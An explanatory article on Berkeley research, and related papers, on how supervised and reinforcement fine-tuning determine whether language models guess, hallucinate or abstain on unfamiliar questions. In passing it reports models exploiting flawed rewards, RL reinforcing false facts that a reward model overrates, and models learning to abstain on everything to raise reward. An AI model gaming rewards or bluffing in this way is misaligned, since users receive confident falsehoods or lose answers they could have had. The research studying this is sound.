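# Sergey Levine's Berkeley Lab on Language Model Fine-Tuning and Hallucination

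## What fine-tuning does, and two earlier studies from the lab

Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, heads the Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL). The lab is best known for robotics and reinforcement learning, but since 2023 some of its members have also studied why language models state falsehoods. Their main result, from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), is that a model tends to respond to questions beyond its knowledge the way it was fine-tuned to respond to other such questions.

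"Levine's lab" is a loose label for the people behind this result. According to the paper's contributions statement, Katie Kang led the project and worked on every part of it. Eric Wallace gave technical guidance and took part in the early discussions that set the project's direction, and Aviral Kumar did much to shape the paper's message and structure. Levine and Claire Tomlin discussed the work and gave feedback throughout.

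### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, developers run a language model over a very large body of writing and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever word comes next. The resulting base model has absorbed many facts, but it is awkward to question. Suppose a user wants a biography of a little-known person and types "Who is Bridget Driscoll?" (Driscoll was the first pedestrian recorded as killed by a motor car in Great Britain.) The model may continue with an answer or with five more questions. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that both naturally follow a question in ordinary text.

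Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with this. Developers pair each prompt with a target response, here a name with a short biography, and continue training the base model on those pairs. The objective is still to predict the next word. After enough pairs, the model responds to "Who is X?" with a biography, even if X appears in none of them.

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes the biographies itself instead of learning from target responses. A person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. RL needs many scores, and accurate ones take work because somebody has to check facts such as whether Driscoll lived in Surrey. Developers therefore often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores, and use its predictions instead.

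A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. The 2025 conference version of the Kang and Wallace paper illustrates this with a sketch of two models. One goes through SFT on detailed biographies, including Driscoll's. When asked who Edith Wilson is, it replies that she was first lady from 1958 to 1962 and the wife of Lyndon Johnson, and adds a wedding year and an early career as a seamstress. (She was married to Woodrow Wilson.) The other goes through SFT on one-line entries, such as one saying that Driscoll died in a motor accident. It replies only that Edith Wilson was a former first lady. Both models copy the form of their training responses, but only the long form requires details that the model cannot supply.

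Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for how well the base model answers a question about it. Kang and Wallace's group test this by showing the base model a few worked examples and then asking the question. A question is unfamiliar if the base model mostly fails it under these conditions, whether it appears in training or in testing. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model can lack knowledge and still be well calibrated if it gives its bad answers low confidence or abstains, for instance by responding "I don't know".

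### The suspicion that SFT teaches guessing

The idea that SFT might itself cause hallucination is older than the lab's experiments. An early version is in Gao (2021), *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. "Behavior cloning" is the general name for training a system to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is a case of it. Gao's point concerns a demonstrator with more information than the imitator. Suppose a biographer has read the coroner's file on Driscoll. Call the contents of the file $h$ and the resulting text $x$. The model sees only the prompt, so the best imitation open to it is an average over everything the file might have contained:

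$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing a text from this distribution is equivalent to picking a file at random, weighted by how plausible each one is to the model, and then writing as if that file were available. The resulting biography sounds well researched, and nothing in it shows that the model guessed, which worried Gao most. Under RL the incentive is different, because a consistently overconfident model receives less reward. But Gao added that models trained with RL learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

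John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought the argument to a wide audience. He holds a Berkeley doctorate and, according to Manke's interview for the university, led the team that developed ChatGPT. In April 2023 he gave a talk at Berkeley, which the university's podcast released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his example. If pretraining text has already linked Star Wars to science fiction, then a fine-tuning pair about the genre of Star Wars only trains the model to output what it has stored. But if the title of the Han Solo spin-off film was missing from the pretraining text, training on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to produce a title it hasn't stored. A correct label can thus teach a model to guess, and the people who write the labels can't easily tell when this happens, because they don't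 know what the base model has stored.

Goldberg developed the argument in more detail that same month. When SFT trains a model on an answer it doesn't know, the model may memorize the question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalize and learn to make things up. RL should correct this over time, because invented answers are mostly wrong and score badly. Goldberg suggested a high reward for a right answer, a medium-low one for abstaining, and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. He also noted that RL can't reinforce abstaining if the model never does it, so some SFT on "I don't know" responses probably has to come first.

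Goldberg wrote that the argument "provably holds", which is too strong. The argument describes what training would encourage if models generalized in this way, but it includes no measurement of whether they do. One reader objected in the comments that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the RL models. Another replied that the chart pooled several model sizes, and that SFT's advantage over RL was small and appeared only in the largest model. A third objection was that the argument assumes fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone. If training changes all of the weights, a pair with an unknown answer might teach the fact, as pretraining does. Nobody in the exchange had data on this, but later work such as *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested it.

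### Copying ChatGPT

Schulman and Goldberg both predicted from the argument that small open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs would learn to make things up, because ChatGPT knew much more than they did. Many groups were training such models at the time. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied them in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, but they were asking whether imitation could close the gap to ChatGPT. Levine was one of the eight authors.

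They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the older GPT-2. They used up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ChatGPT output on many subjects, drawn from about 50,000 conversations users had posted online, a published set of ChatGPT answers to some 24,000 questions, and 10,000 exchanges from Discord chatbots. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers judged about 70% of the best copies' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

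Results were much worse on tests of factual knowledge. The same training lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-answer pairs in the style of the benchmark, and training on those pairs raised accuracy.

| Natural Questions accuracy (%) | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Targeted question-answer pairs |
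|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The copies had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. GPT-4, acting as judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the base model's outputs and in 98% of the outputs after full imitation training. In one example, a copy explained the difference between two RL algorithms in a neat list in which every item was wrong. Crowd workers with no background in a subject were unlikely to catch such errors. Using a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

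Gudibande and colleagues attributed the fall from 17 to 10 to a mismatch between chatty training data and a benchmark that expects terse answers. This is quite plausible because Natural Questions counts an answer as right only if it matches a reference string exactly. A copy that puts the right name in a friendly sentence can lose the point without stating anything false. The fall could also fit Schulman's prediction, and the paper's discussion section cites Schulman, Gao and Goldberg for the view that new knowledge in fine-tuning trains a model to guess, but the paper did not test that view.

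The targeted result seems to conflict with the guessing account. The base LLaMA models got at most a fifth of the benchmark right, so they presumably didn't know many of ChatGPT's 6,000 answers. If training on unknown answers mainly does damage, accuracy should not have risen by five and seven points. The two could still be compatible. The targeted answers were only a few words long, which suits exact matching. Plain accuracy also does not penalize wrong answers, so a model that guesses at every question can gain points while producing more falsehoods. Settling the question would have required sorting the training pairs by whether the base model already knew the answer, as the 2024 paper does, and then counting wrong answers separately from abstentions.

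### The optimal constant solution

The other forerunner has nothing to do with chatbots. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, asked what a neural network outputs when an input is unlike its training data. The usual belief was that anything might come out, often with high confidence. Kang and colleagues found instead that, as inputs get stranger, the outputs tend to drift towards a single constant, and that this constant is close to what they call the optimal constant solution:

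$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathbb{R}^m} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $m$ is the number of outputs. The formula doesn't include the input, so the optimal constant solution is the best single prediction to make for every case without looking at any of them. It depends on the loss. For an ordinary classifier, which outputs a probability for each class, it is the frequency of each class in the training set, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. For a network trained on squared error, it is the average label. For a network that predicts a mean and a spread, it is the overall mean with a wide spread.

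The evidence covers eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. For each, Kang and colleagues trained a network, then tested it on shifted inputs such as noisy photographs, sketches in place of photographs, or skin images from patients in another country. They measured how far the inputs had shifted by training a separate simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. Its score ranged from 0.5, if it could not tell them apart, to 1, if it always could. The higher this score, the closer the network's predictions were to the optimal constant solution. The networks that predict a spread predicted a larger one as the shift grew, which is evidence against the explanation that shifted inputs merely shrink all of a network's outputs towards zero. In a classifier, such shrinking would look the same as falling back on even odds. The evidence for text is weaker because it comes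 from only one dataset, and the group kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified, which may well be the ones where its predictions were weakest anyway.

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features $\phi(x)$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a fixed bias vector $b$, and applies a simple nonlinear function. Kang and colleagues propose that training tunes $W$ to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so $W\phi(x)$ is smaller than usual, and this shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. By the end, the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate the output. They measured the shrinkage in networks trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs, and saw the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet. They also calculated what the networks would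 output if the late features were exactly zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant solution. Their theory is limited to a simplified type of network, in which the learned bias matches the optimal constant solution only if the training examples nearest the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the whole set.

The pattern can also fail, consistent with the mechanism, when a very unusual input still activates the features that the network relies on. Adversarial inputs are images altered by calculation to fool the network. On adversarial digits, the features grew larger instead of smaller, and the predictions moved away from the constant. Something similar happened without an adversary when the group added speckled noise to photographs of faces, and a network that estimates age predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven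 texture as wrinkles, though they are not sure.

What makes the finding useful is that the constant depends on the training objective, which a designer can choose. The worked example uses CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A system may name a class or abstain. It earns +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A class picked at random is right one time in ten, so on average it earns

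$$0.1 \times (+1) + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

A network can instead be trained to predict the reward of each of the eleven actions, with the system taking the action that has the highest prediction. The optimal constant solution, meaning the best set of predictions that ignores the image, is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the photographs get noisier, the predictions drift towards those values, so the system abstains more often even though it never trained on noisy photographs. An ordinary classifier's predictions drift towards 10% for each class. Abstaining is never the correct label in its training data, so it keeps choosing a class, and once the images are unreadable it loses an average of 3.5 points per image.

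In tests on four datasets, the two approaches earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became stranger, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned more than the classifier, which almost never abstained. The classifier is a weak baseline, because its setup did not encourage abstaining. It could be given a rule to name a class only when its probability exceeds 80%, the break-even point under these rewards. Kang and colleagues also tested a classifier with a rule of this kind, but they calibrated it on the shifted images themselves, which a real system could not do in advance. The reward predictor came fairly close to matching it. The comparison is better read as a demonstration that the choice of objective determines a network's default output on unfamiliar images than as a case for the method, which they did not present as the best available.

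How well the fallback works depends on the constant. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) is mainly about networks whose outputs become extreme on distant inputs. It accepts the finding for networks with high-dimensional inputs, but adds that a plausible middling constant can be more dangerous than an extreme output because people are less likely to suspect it. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) extends part of the result to certain pretrained models for tabular data. It proves that they give the same prediction for every sufficiently distant input, assuming their attention becomes nearly uniform over the training data.

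The idea changes in two ways when applied to fine-tuned language models. First, an unfamiliar input may not look unusual. A noisy photograph looks different from the training photographs, but "Who is Edith Wilson?" looks just like "Who is Bridget Driscoll?", and the model may lack the knowledge from pretraining to answer one of them. Second, the constant that the model falls back on is different. A network without pretraining falls back on an average over all of its training labels, whereas Kang, Wallace and colleagues proposed that a fine-tuned language model falls back on a "blind guess" fitted only to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. Their experiments track the models' responses and do not measure the size of internal features, so the shrinking-feature mechanism remains a finding about the 2023 networks.

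## The trivia and multiple-choice experiments: what a model says when it does not know

Fine-tuning on a question is easy when the base model already associates it with the right answer, because training only has to bring that answer out. When the association is missing, the model could memorize the pair, but there is a cheaper way to lower the training loss. It can learn which responses are common for such questions and give those, whatever the question. Kang and colleagues, in their hallucination paper, call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

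$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P(y), s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its supervision (a target response in SFT, a reward function in RL), and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P(y)$ is a probability distribution over responses. As in the optimal constant solution, it does not depend on the input, but here the sum covers only the unfamiliar examples. If a fine-tuning set has 9,000 familiar questions and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, the 9,000 have no effect on $P_{\text{unf}}$.

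The hypothesis is that a model learns $P_{\text{unf}}$ for the unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning and then falls back on it for other unfamiliar questions. This requires some internal signal of whether the model knows an answer, and the paper cites earlier work that found signs of one. If the hypothesis is right, a developer can control the fallback by choosing how to supervise the unfamiliar examples.

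### How the lab scored unfamiliarity

The experiments used TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short free-text answers, and MMLU, which has four-option exam questions on many academic subjects. The main model was Meta's Llama 2 7B. For TriviaQA, Kang's group sampled 12 of the base model's answers to each question and classified a training question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong.

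For MMLU, the score was the negative log likelihood of the correct letter, $-\ln p$, with a cutoff of 0.36. Since $e^{-0.36} \approx 0.70$, a question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter less than about 70% probability. This standard is loose, because a model that gives the right letter 65% probability will usually pick it, so the "unfamiliar" questions included some that the base model mostly got right. The group used the cutoffs only to sort the training examples. At test time, it looked at how responses changed over the whole range of scores, using questions from the same source as the training questions so that style would not differ.

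### Changing the labels

In SFT, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is how often each response occurs among the unfamiliar examples. On MMLU, Kang and colleagues trained one model on data in which the letters A to D were equally common among both familiar and unfamiliar examples. For a second model, they kept this mix for the familiar examples but used only B and C, in equal numbers, as labels for the unfamiliar ones. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards 25% for each letter and the second towards an even split between B and C. Separate plots for each correct letter show that the second model drifted this way even when the answer was A or D, which uncertainty about hard questions would not produce by itself.

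On the least familiar questions, the first model does no better than chance but is well calibrated, because it gives each letter a probability of about 25% and each is correct about a quarter of the time. The second model gives B and C about 50% each, which is twice as high as it should be if the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters. So the fallback is well calibrated only if the labels on the unfamiliar training examples have the same distribution as the correct answers to the unfamiliar test questions.

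TriviaQA had three versions of the training data:

- In the first, every question had its true answer. The model's answers became increasingly wrong as questions became less familiar.
- In the second, the unfamiliar questions had the label "I don't know" instead. The model mostly answered familiar questions correctly and abstained more and more on unfamiliar ones.
- The third had as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but on randomly chosen questions. The model's tendency to abstain did not vary with familiarity.

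The third model is the important control. If any exposure to "I don't know" made a model more cautious where caution was needed, the second and third models would have behaved alike, but they did not. A user can infer from the second model's abstention that its answer would probably have been wrong, but can't infer this from the third's. The first model may well have assigned a low probability to each of many candidate answers, which would be reasonable calibration in a technical sense, but a user sees only one of those answers, stated as fact.

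The 2025 conference version repeats the TriviaQA runs, both SFT and RL, with Mistral 7B in place of Llama 2, and reports the same patterns. The patterns are therefore less likely to be specific to one model, though both models are small and date from 2023.

The formula fits TriviaQA less well than MMLU. Asked "Who painted this?", a model that doesn't know probably still uses the question and guesses a painter. A blind guess, taken literally, would ignore the question and might be a year or a river. The group sorted the TriviaQA responses only into correct, incorrect and "I don't know", which does not distinguish the two kinds of guess. The MMLU runs are therefore the better evidence for $P_{\text{unf}}$ as defined, while the TriviaQA runs support the looser claim that labels on unfamiliar examples determine whether a model guesses or abstains.

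### Changing the reward

In RL, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the way of responding that gets the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues let the models abstain, by choosing a fifth option E on MMLU or answering "I don't know" on TriviaQA, and compared two reward functions. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. For abstaining, the first gave −3 and the second gave 0.

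A random guess among four letters earns on average

$$0.25 \times (+2) + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

This is more than the −3 for abstaining under the first reward function but less than the 0 under the second, so the blind guess is to pick a letter under the first and to abstain under the second. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ on average, which is better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero under the first function, but only when $p$ is above 60% under the second.

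As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward function accordingly guessed more, and those trained with the second abstained more. Both started from the same SFT, which had taught them to abstain half of the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA, so RL had abstentions to reinforce or remove. Goldberg had recommended this kind of preparation. The group found a similar fallback in models trained to predict rewards, and that finding became the basis for its work on biographies.

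These RL results are consistent with the blind-guess account, but also with a model that estimates its chance of being right on each question and maximizes its expected reward. Such a model would also guess under the first reward function and abstain under the second. The two accounts predict the same behavior on wholly unfamiliar questions but differ when the model is, say, 45% confident. If abstaining earns 0, expected reward favors abstaining on such a question, while $P_{\text{unf}}$ does not clearly favor either choice. Kang and colleagues concede that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions and that many real ones fall in a "middle ground". For example, a model may know that Edith Wilson was a first lady but not when.

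The experiments have two other limitations. A high unfamiliarity score shows that the base model failed, but not why. Some MMLU questions need calculation or several steps of reasoning, and a model can fail them while having every relevant fact. The experiments therefore support a claim about questions the base model gets wrong, which is enough for a developer to relabel data, but they don't show that missing knowledge is the reason. The second limitation is that the group used LoRA (low-rank adaptation) throughout, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. This leaves less room to memorize new facts than full training does, and probably makes the model more likely to learn a shared fallback. It may also have limited factual forgetting, which is another possible cause of wrong answers after fine-tuning.

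### Benchmarks that reward guessing

The lab's first reward function is equivalent to the scoring of an ordinary exam, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. Multiplying those scores by five and subtracting three gives the lab's rewards, +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong answer or a blank. Neither step changes which response is best. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most AI benchmarks are scored like this exam and that developers who compete on them end up with models that bluff. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

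They checked ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine used strictly right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which an abstention may still score below a fair answer with a hallucination in it. Under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer of

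$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 at 90%. The lab's second reward function also fits this rule. Dividing its values by two gives +1 for a right answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, which corresponds to a threshold of 60%.

The paper also has a theory of where the errors come from. For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. They also reproduce OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy well before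 RL and less well afterward. This is compatible with the Berkeley account, which takes the gaps in a base model's knowledge as given and describes how fine-tuning affects the model's answers when it doesn't know.

The paper's argument is weakest in the step from benchmarks to training. A benchmark is not a training reward, and the paper has no experiment showing that pursuing benchmark scores made any particular model guess more. The lab's RL runs do show the effect of using right-or-wrong grading as the reward, and later groups have tested this on newer models.

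### Paying models to abstain

The most direct test is *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and two universities that compares models trained with two different rewards. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The ternary reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering and abstaining have the same expected reward at 50% confidence. The RL algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one response abstains and another is wrong, the binary reward gives both −1 and the model learns nothing from the difference, whereas the ternary reward favors the abstention.

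They compared these with SFT on true answers and with R-Tuning, a form of SFT that resembles the lab's second TriviaQA labeling. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" if none was right. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B without search, averaged over four question-answering benchmarks.

| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
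|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels (R-Tuning) | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| RL, binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| RL, ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

These results, from another group and a newer model, are good support for the Berkeley findings. The model abstained on about 15% of questions before training, but both kinds of training that never favored abstaining eliminated this behavior. Relabeling reduced wrong answers but also reduced correct ones by more than a third. The ternary reward reduced wrong answers further, with very few correct answers lost compared with the original model, although the binary reward produced the most correct answers.

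The trained model is still not well calibrated on every benchmark. On MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining several facts, it got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong. About a third of its attempts were correct, but answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above one half. Qwen2.5 7B abstained much more often, on about 91% of the MuSiQue questions.

Training can also teach a model to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer often drive a model to abstain on every question. A model that is usually wrong can raise its average reward at once by never answering, without learning to tell good answers from bad. When every sampled response is an abstention, all of them earn 0, so none is above average and learning stops. A scoring rule can therefore be a poor one to train on even if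 its optimum is right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai's proposal.

One response is to vary the reward for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a base reward of $1 - p$ for abstaining, where $p$ is the model's estimated chance of being right on that question. The expected reward for answering is $p$, so answering is better than abstaining when $p$ exceeds one half. The expected gap between the two is $2p - 1$, the same as with the ternary reward. The method adds a correction during training that lowers the reward for abstaining if the model abstains too much and raises it if the model abstains too little.

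*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further and gives an openly uncertain response the same reward as a correct answer. A model could therefore maximize its reward by always abstaining. But Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a test of facts about often obscure entities, and on 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. According to the paper, this happened because abstaining only when the model was not confident was the smallest change in behavior that earned a high reward.

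The idea of a separate reward for abstaining is older than chatbots. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) credits a version to Godin and colleagues in 2019. A different approach is to have the model always answer and state its confidence. Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* describes it, combines a reward for correctness with a Brier score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

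$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

which is smallest at $q = p$. Both overstating and understating confidence therefore cost reward. A model trained in this way has no fixed threshold, and users can decide for themselves how much confidence they require.

### Current models

Leading models still differ widely in how often they abstain. The company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining, so it has the same 50% threshold as the ternary reward. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first, and even the best models scored just above 0.

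The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a model that knows a great deal can have a high rate but few wrong answers overall. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while accuracy rose by four points. Testing a finished model can't establish which training method caused such a fall. OpenAI's own hallucination figures for Astra, which use a different measure, are far lower. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the figure changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours.

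Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 moved the other way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, then the highest accuracy on record. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5, which means it answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly. The extra errors cancelled out the gain in accuracy in the net score.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and abstains or answers only partly on the rest. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would put Fable 5.1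 about nine points ahead.

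## The biography and plot experiments: a reward model that does not overrate unknown claims

Relabeling a trivia question with "I don't know" works because the model either has the answer or doesn't. A biography contains many facts, and the model may have stored only some of them. The ideal training target keeps those and leaves out the rest, whereas replacing the whole biography with "I don't know" would discard them all. Writing such a target for each person requires checking, claim by claim, what this particular base model has stored, which Kang and colleagues considered resource-intensive.

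RL does not need such targets, because it scores biographies that the model itself writes. But the scores usually come from a reward model, which is also a fine-tuned language model with gaps in its knowledge, so it has to guess when it scores a claim about an obscure person.

### What a reward model predicts when it cannot judge

The group returned to MMLU and TriviaQA to test how reward models score answers to unfamiliar questions. The reward model took a question and a proposed answer and predicted 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not. Among the familiar training examples, half of the proposed answers were correct. The unfamiliar examples came in two versions, one with only correct answers and one with only incorrect ones. The blind guess $P_{\text{unf}}$ is therefore 1 in the first version and 0 in the second.

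Both reward models separated correct from incorrect answers on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the proposed answer was right. Every training label in both versions was accurate, so a reward model can learn to give high scores to unfamiliar claims even without labeling errors.

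### Why overrating does the harm

For biographies and plots, the lab gives +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. A biography with three true facts earns 6. Adding a false fact should reduce this to 3, so RL should teach the language model to leave it out. If the reward model scores the false fact as true, the longer biography earns 8, and RL reinforces the false fact.

The opposite mistake does less harm. Suppose the fourth fact is true but the reward model scores it as false. The biography then gets a reward of 3 instead of 8, and the language model learns to omit a detail it could have included. The reader loses some information but does not read anything false. Overrating errors are also unlikely to cancel out, because RL tries many responses and reinforces the ones the reward model scores highest, including those it scores too high by mistake.

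Levine and Kumar had worked on a similar problem in robotics and control. In offline RL, a system learns from a fixed log of past actions and cannot try new ones. It estimates the value of each possible action and picks the one with the highest estimate. This is often an action that the log barely covers and that the system has overestimated. Conservative Q-Learning, which Kumar, Levine and two colleagues published in 2020, adds a term to the training loss that lowers the estimates for such actions. Kang's group cites this work as a precedent, but makes its reward model conservative through the choice of training data instead of a change to the loss.

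### The recipe

The group's procedure for training a conservative reward model has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model with SFT to do the task, or show it a few worked examples.
2. Have it respond to a set of task prompts.
3. Label the responses with their true rewards.
4. Train the reward model, starting from the same base model, on the labeled responses.

This works because the biographies and the reward model come from the same base model. Suppose the base model has not stored where Bridget Driscoll lived. When it writes her biography, it will probably invent a town, and the fact-checker will mark the claim as false. The reward model has the same gap, so it is trained to give a low score to a claim it cannot assess. After thousands of such examples, it should give low scores to other claims it cannot assess. If a more knowledgeable model wrote the biographies, it would often name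 the right town. The reward model would then be trained to give high scores to claims it cannot assess, as in the version of the short-answer experiment where all unfamiliar answers were correct.

The name "conservative" is slightly misleading, because the recipe should produce scores that match how often the base model's guesses are true, which is closer to good calibration than to pessimism. Some details are easy to guess, such as the nationality of a person with a French name. The base model will often get these right, so the reward model will learn to score them higher.

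### The experiment

Kang and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the base model and took their prompts from WikiBios and WikiPlots, datasets built from Wikipedia entries on people and on books and films, respectively. The prompts were "Write a biography for [name]." and "What is the premise of [title]?". The SFT target was the first sentence of the entry. The biography task had 104,539 training examples and the plot task had 10,000, with about 5,000 test prompts for each.

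The true rewards came from FActScore, an automated fact-checking pipeline that uses GPT-3.5 to split a response into single facts and judge each one using retrieved text. FActScore was too slow and expensive to run on every response during RL, so the group used it to label 10,000 responses for each reward model. The group trained the conservative reward model on Llama 2 7B's responses and the standard one on GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts. In both cases, it trained one network to split a response into facts and another to predict whether each fact was true. RL started from the SFT model and used PPO, a common RL algorithm, with identical settings apart from the reward model.

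The group first had both reward models score new responses from the SFT model. On unfamiliar prompts the standard reward model greatly overestimated the true reward, while the conservative one did not. The difference carried over to the models trained with them:

| Average share of facts that are true | SFT | RL, standard reward model | RL, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
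| Plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The 60% threshold from the short-answer runs applies here to each fact. Treating the shares in the table as the chance that a fact is true, an average fact in the standard RL biographies earns

$$0.53 \times (+2) + 0.47 \times (-3) = -0.35$$

so the model would have done better, by the true reward, to write less. This is what one would expect if training had pursued an inflated reward. A penalty for straying too far from the SFT model may also have held it back, but the conservative run had the same penalty and ended up above 60% on both tasks.

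A model can raise its share of true facts just by saying less, so the number of true facts matters too. At every level of familiarity, the conservative RL model stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones. It stated about as many true facts as the standard RL model.

One test prompt asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson. The SFT model described Sam as a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The conservative RL model described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is correct except for the format. Counting true facts does not measure how informative each one is. For the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named the characters, the actresses and the town, with some errors, while the conservative RL model mentioned only two elderly sisters living together in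 Maine.

### Other explanations for the gap

The conference version lists the narrow range of tasks as a limitation. The design also allows other explanations for the gap, which the paper does not test.

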